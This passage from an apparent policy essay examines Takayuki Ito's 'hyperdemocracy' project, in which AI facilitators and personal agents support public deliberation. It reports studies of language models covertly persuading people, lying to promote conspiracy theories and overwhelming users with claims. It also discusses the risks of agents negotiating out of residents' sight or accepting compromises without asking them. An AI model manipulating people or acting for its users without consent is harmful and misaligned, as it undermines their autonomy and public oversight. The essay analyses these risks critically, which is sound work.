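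In the final report on his first CREST project, Ito writes that the team was using a controlled experiment to analyse how acceptable people find biased facilitation. JST's final evaluation confirms that the team ran a controlled experiment on what kinds of agent intervention society would accept. Neither document gives the result. In fiscal 2023, Ito still listed acceptance as a subject for future analysis, but added that people were already starting to accept the agents.

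Even a clear result would answer only part of the question, because people may accept biased facilitation without noticing the bias or because it favours their side. A useful experiment would tell participants about the bias and include people whose position it harmed.

### How persuasive could an agent become?

Language models are now more persuasive in text than the best human persuaders researchers have tested against them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). AI moved opinions on British policies 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. It was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

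The AI's advantage appears to come from the number of claims it can make. It made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, or one every 20 or 30 seconds. People can in principle reject the reasons they are given, but few can check them that quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the experimental conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones (*R*² = 0.89 against 0.75). Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (*r* = 0.05).

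D-Agree's older agent could not manipulate participants. In the prejudice study, it posted about once for every three participant posts and mostly asked short questions. The personal agents in Ito's newer design talk privately with users to learn their preferences, and could change those preferences in the process. This setting is much closer to the one Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

Covert influence seems much weaker when the subject rarely comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used an ordinary chatbot, another used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent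 of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't have to sit through a persuasive conversation.

This is reassuring about everyday chatbots, but it applies less well to hyperdemocracy. People join a public consultation to discuss a particular policy, so an agent there does not have to wait for the subject to come up. Even a short-lived effect could influence the decision. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a city could already have made its decision by then.

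### Safeguards

Ito's group set up a committee on ethical, legal and social issues as early as December 2017, when its system was still called COLLAGREE. Hamada, Matsuo and Ito (2018) describe the committee in *ELSI委員会による合意形成システムと社会との融和*. The prejudice study contains the most specific safeguards. Its researchers told participants about the agent's role, named it "AI facilitator", gave it no ethnic identity and excluded it from the team that wrote the proposal. They did not reveal their hypothesis, but afterwards they explained that the study aimed to improve relations between ethnic groups. For future systems, they recommend continuous monitoring of the agent's prompts, better detection of prejudiced content and a way for participants to report bias.

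The label is probably the weakest of these measures. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a test on 60 British policy issues on which earlier research had found that AI could persuade people. A label alone had little effect. A card that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions reduced persuasion on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. The label "AI facilitator" lets residents know that an AI is writing to them, but they also need to know what the organisers have told it to achieve.

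Requiring the agents to be accurate would also help. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a language model. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Telling a model to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theory. Ito's proposed fact-checker should therefore check the agents as well as the citizens, although it would not catch a biased choice of questions.

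Ito and his colleagues do not specify who would write an agent's instructions, whether participants could read them, or who would investigate a report of bias. They set no general limit on how much an agent may write and no general rule on whether it may argue for a position. Ito's outline has agents pay attention to each participant's emotions, but it contains no rule against using that knowledge to persuade.

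The group already has a method for detecting some of this bias. Its prejudice study randomly assigned people to agents with different prompting policies. A city could do the same with a real proposal, giving some groups an agent that asks first about benefits and others one that asks first about drawbacks. If similar residents then reached different conclusions, the city would know that the agent's questions had affected the result, and by how much.

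## Can agents represent citizens, and who makes the final decision?

Agents can already present a person's views and draft compromises, but Ito has not shown that they represent people accurately or settled who would approve the agreements they reach. His claim that these agreements would be legitimate depends on both, because he expects people to regard an agreement as their own even when software did much of the work of reaching it.

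### Efficiency and ownership

In his outline of the project, Ito writes that people can reach a consensus that is "proactive and satisfying", while agents can reach one that is "super-efficient and super-rational". He says hyperdemocracy "solves the trade-off" between the two. The Japanese abstract for his Mie University talk describes the human side more clearly, in terms of *shutaikan*, the feeling of having acted for oneself, and *nattokukan*, the feeling of having been convinced.

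Suppose 1,000 residents disagree about a travel pass. If every pair of them talked for ten minutes, each resident would spend about 166 hours in conversation. Their agents could hold the same 499,500 conversations in parallel overnight and present a compromise in the morning. But no resident would have heard the objections to it or decided to give way, so the agreement might not feel like theirs. The more residents take part, the less time the agents save. Ito says agents will attend to each participant's emotions while they collect opinions, but he does not explain how this would resolve the conflict between involving residents and saving them time.

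Even if agents could reliably make people feel that a decision was theirs, that feeling would not make the decision legitimate. Suppose officials fix the price of the pass in advance and tell residents that their agents negotiated it. The residents may be delighted, but the officials have deceived them. Now suppose residents debate the price openly and vote, and a third of them lose. The losers may stay unhappy for years, but the decision is still legitimate because the procedure was fair.

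In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore sets out a stricter standard. She explains that deliberative democrats consider laws legitimate only if they come from public, inclusive deliberation among free and equal people. Citizens have a right to understand the reasons for the rules they live under. She therefore rejects using AI merely to add up opinions. A detailed picture of what everyone wants could be a good starting point for deliberation, but it contains no exchange of reasons.

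Ito could reply that *nattoku* means more than satisfaction. It usually means accepting something because one sees the reason for it, which is close to Landemore's standard. But people need time to hear the reasons, so the same trade-off applies. Feelings are also an unreliable guide to what happened, as the "illusion of inclusion" in Google DeepMind's charity experiment showed.

Ito's project has the means to separate these questions. His annual report for fiscal 2021, *2021年度年次報告書*, lists a study of Sapporo's environmental plan by Susumu Ohnuma, who leads the project's social scientists, and two colleagues. They treat the fairness of the procedure and the expected outcome as separate factors in public acceptance. A trial of hyperdemocracy could do the same by asking people both whether they had a fair chance to influence an agreement and whether they like it.

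### What a personal agent has to get right

To represent someone, a personal agent must learn her preferences and bargain for them. Ito's team has built these two parts separately but has not reported a trial that combines them. The negotiating agents start with explicit preferences, so they avoid the hard problem of finding out what a real person wants.

Nobody can state all their preferences in advance. Suppose a resident has told her agent that she would pay more for her pass but opposes a higher age limit. Another agent then proposes keeping the price and age limit unchanged but making the pass invalid before nine in the morning. She travels to work at eight but has never told her agent this, so it must guess her view, abstain or ask her. A guess may be wrong, abstaining gives up her influence, and asking takes up her time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests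 that an agent could vote on legislation but ask its user directly about the issues she cares about most. This is sensible, but the agent has to identify those issues, and it may not recognise the morning restriction as one of them.

An agent can also know a person's opinions and still give poor advice. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) describes an experiment on this by Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki during Japan's lower-house election of 8 February 2026. They created 36,300 imaginary voters who differed in gender, region and views on 12 issues, such as nuclear power and the consumption tax. They asked five AI models from OpenAI, Google and xAI which party each voter should support.

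Voters' policy views changed the models' recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while gender and region changed them by only 0.5 to 7. But all five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, even though other parties held broadly similar positions.

Hall and Miyazaki traced the pattern to the sources the models could access. The party's newspaper, *Akahata*, is free online, while Japan's major news outlets block AI companies' software from collecting their articles. The models often cited the party's material as ordinary news. A general left-wing bias does not explain the result, because three of the five models mostly recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party when given no policy views.

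The experiment shows how an adviser can misread a voter's interests, though it cannot show whether anyone would have followed the advice, because the voters were imaginary. A real voter might prefer another left-leaning party because she trusts its leader or thinks it can win her district. A list of policy views does not contain these reasons, and the models instead used whatever they could find online. A personal agent could make the same mistake when it chooses between two compromises that fit its user's stated views equally well.

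A German study found a different pattern of errors. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the policy preferences and priorities of 6,022 survey respondents. Following its advice would have brought most respondents' votes closer to their policy views. Yet it recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

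Agents can therefore help most of their users and still distort the overall result. Let *s* be the share of residents who support a plan, *a* the share of supporters whose agents wrongly oppose it, and *b* the share of opponents whose agents wrongly support it. Support among the agents is then

*s*′ = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b*

Suppose 52 per cent of residents support the plan. If agents misread 5 per cent of people on each side, support among the agents is 51.8 per cent and the plan still passes. If they misread 5 per cent of supporters and no opponents, support falls to 49.4 per cent and the plan fails. The second set of agents makes about half as many mistakes, but its mistakes change the decision because they all go the same way. Agents that use the same language model and read the same websites are likely to make one-sided mistakes like these.

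### Agreement without people

Ito's group has also studied how software can find agreement among opinions that no person has expressed. Ding and Ito (2023), in *Self-Agreement*, wanted to train a small language model for this task without paying people to write or rate examples. They took 1,000 questions from the website Yahoo! Answers and had GPT-3 write three compatible opinions and three conflicting ones on each. GPT-3 then wrote four possible agreements for each set of three. Another model, based on Google's BERT, scored how similar each agreement was to each opinion, and the software kept the agreement with the highest total:

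*a*\* = argmaxₐ Σₖ *M*(*o*ₖ, *a*)

Here *o*ₖ is one of the opinions, *a* is a possible agreement, and *M* is their similarity, from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (full support). Ding and Ito used the results to train a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In tests it scored 0.86 on compatible opinions and 0.81 on conflicting ones, close to the scores of GPT-3, which is 25 times larger.

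This is a good result for a small model, but the score measures similarity, not consent. In one example, three opinions each name a different country (India, China and the United States) as the one with the best development indicators. GPT-3 wrote "we agree" that all three were top countries, which nobody had said. Ding and Ito's model wrote the same but added that a disagreement remained. The addition makes the statement more honest, but it also makes it a summary of a dispute rather than an agreement.

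Adding up the scores can also sacrifice a minority. Suppose eight people out of ten share a view. An agreement that scores 0.9 with each of them and 0.1 with the other two totals 7.4, which beats the 7.0 total of an agreement that scores 0.7 with everybody. Under a rule that protects the least satisfied person, the second agreement would win. Whoever writes the formula makes a political choice between these rules.

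Ding and Ito contrast their method with that of Michiel Bakker and colleagues, who had earlier trained a much larger model on human ratings. More than 70 per cent of people preferred that model's consensus statements to those of models that were only prompted. Ding and Ito treat the human ratings as an expense, which is reasonable when the aim is to train a cheap model. But in a public decision, people's own judgements are the only good evidence that they agree.

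The project has also used simulated citizens at workshops in the city of Saga, where they contributed opinions and software organised what people said face to face. Ito's *2024年度年次報告書*, his report for fiscal 2024, adds that the system won the top prize in the Urban Data Challenge, a national competition, and that other cities, including Nagoya and Odawara, have since used it. AgreeBit sells market researchers a similar product, D-Persona, a panel of AI personas that answers surveys.

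A simulated citizen imitates a type of person, such as a young mother who drives to work, while a personal agent acts for one identifiable resident. Both might use the same language model and write the same sentence, but the resident can tell her agent that it is wrong. Nobody has that authority over the simulated mother, and real mothers have not agreed to let it speak for them. Its output can still be useful if it includes a problem that the meeting has overlooked, because someone can then ask real parents about it. But counting that output as support for a proposal would add a vote that no citizen cast. The大 designers also control how easily the simulation changes its position, so they could produce agreement by adjusting a setting.

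A personal agent can drift towards this kind of imitation. If it has no information about its user's views on morning travel and infers them from her age and district, it presents the views of a type of person as hers. A safer design would mark such inferences and keep them out of any count until she confirms them.

### When agents talk among themselves

Ito does not explain how agents talking among themselves got in the way of people in the Indonesian trials. One possible cause is the number of posts the agents wrote. Ten agents that each post once a minute can produce 1,200 posts in two hours, as many as 400 people writing three posts each.

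Agents may also draw people towards their own ideas. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in groups of humans and agents at first adopted others' ideas much more than the agents did. Because the agents changed less, groups with enough of them converged on the agents' starting position. Especially stubborn agents weakened the consensus but had even more influence over its content.

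Agents do not always have this effect. Ito's fiscal 2024 report also describes a brainstorming study in which agents with different roles worked with people, and the number and variety of ideas rose. Perhaps agents help when they respond to people and hinder discussion when they respond mainly to each other, but testing this would require a direct comparison of the two.

The Indonesian finding is a serious problem for hyperdemocracy, because agents would have to negotiate with one another on their users' behalf to become "super-efficient". Moving these negotiations out of the forum would leave people room to talk but hide the reasons for a compromise. Publishing every exchange would give people even more to read. A better design would probably have agents negotiate separately and return with two or three options, each with its reasons and the main objections, for people to discuss and change.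 This would be slower than letting agents reach the final agreement, but people would still do the deliberating.

### Who has the final say?

Ito leaves this question open. In *2023年度年次報告書*, his report for fiscal 2023, he describes agents as people's proxies, which will mediate decisions and support group decision-making. People still make the final decision if agents only support them, but they may not if agents mediate as their proxies. The website of the Takayuki Ito Lab describes "people and AI agents reaching agreement", as if agents were themselves parties to the agreement.

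A resident would need to know whether her agent can accept a compromise without asking her, whether she can withdraw that acceptance later, who is responsible if the agent misrepresents her, and whether the city must follow the result. Neither Ito's outline of the project nor his annual reports for fiscal 2020 to 2024 contain rules on any of these questions.

People still make the final decision in the systems they use today. AgreeBit describes the last step of a D-Agree discussion as further talk and a vote on the ideas the software has organised. The project's researchers have also studied a dispute about who should decide. Ito's report for fiscal 2022, *2022年度年次報告書*, describes how they applied their Discussion Quality Index to a public deliberation on whether a local referendum should settle the restart of a nuclear plant.

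Liat Lavi, of the Bezalel Academy of Arts and Design, would give agents more power than Ito has proposed, but is clearer about who controls them. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes that every citizen have an agent that votes on each piece of legislation. Citizens would decide how much freedom their agents had and could step in on any issue. Lavi compares this to hiring a lawyer, who works for the client but knows the subject better.

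The proposal assumes that developers will have solved problems of error, bias and security. Even then, Lavi worries that people could manipulate the agents with false information online, and that leaders would have to build the system and then give up their power. Lavi is less convincing on privacy, arguing that armies and banks protect their secrets and that people now care less about political anonymity. But a secret ballot also protects voters from relatives and employers, who could demand to see the instructions a voter gave an agent.

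Giving each citizen a personal agent would not fully resolve the conflict that the political scientist James Fishkin identified among mass participation, political equality and deliberation. A referendum offers participation and equality without much deliberation, while a randomly selected assembly offers equality and deliberation to only a few people. Personal agents could represent everyone, cast one vote each and exchange reasons, but the citizens themselves would not be deliberating. They would also be equal only if the agents represented them equally well, and agents that work better in English than in Dari would represent Dari speakers less well.

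Landemore would keep people deliberating but not require them all to join one discussion. Many people could work online on different parts of a question while algorithms handle the complexity. Alternatively, many randomly selected assemblies could take turns, so that their members hear the full range of views over time. She also considers using AI to predict what a mass deliberation would conclude, and thinks the benefits might outweigh concerns about legitimacy up to a point. This may be the best argument for letting agents deliberate on people's behalf. To use it, Ito would need evidence that the agents' agreements are better as well as faster.

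At Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that the engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025, citizens can already describe a problem to a chatbot, which asks questions and drafts a proposal. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* (2026), the party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms that it matches her experience. If enough people support the idea, the party's lawmakers may submit it to parliament. On divisive issues, the party holds a direct vote and does not act without consensus. Habermolt, a debate system built in Singapore, similarly lets users read what their personal agents have argued for them and correct it at any time.

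Approval protects a citizen's words but does not guarantee her any influence. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Rewiring Democracy Now* that one version of Team Mirai's manifesto attracted about 9,700 suggestions, 98 per cent of them through a chatbot. The party accepted 190 of the chatbot suggestions, or about 2 per cent, and 158 of the roughly 200 that people made directly. The people who made direct suggestions may have been more experienced or proposed smaller changes, but it was clearly much easier to submit a suggestion through the chatbot than to have it accepted.

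Anno decides which suggestions to accept, and voters can remove him if they dislike the results. Hyperdemocracy does not yet have anyone in that role. If 100,000 agents agree on a travel pass that residents turn out to hate, they have nobody to vote out unless the city council has adopted the agreement.
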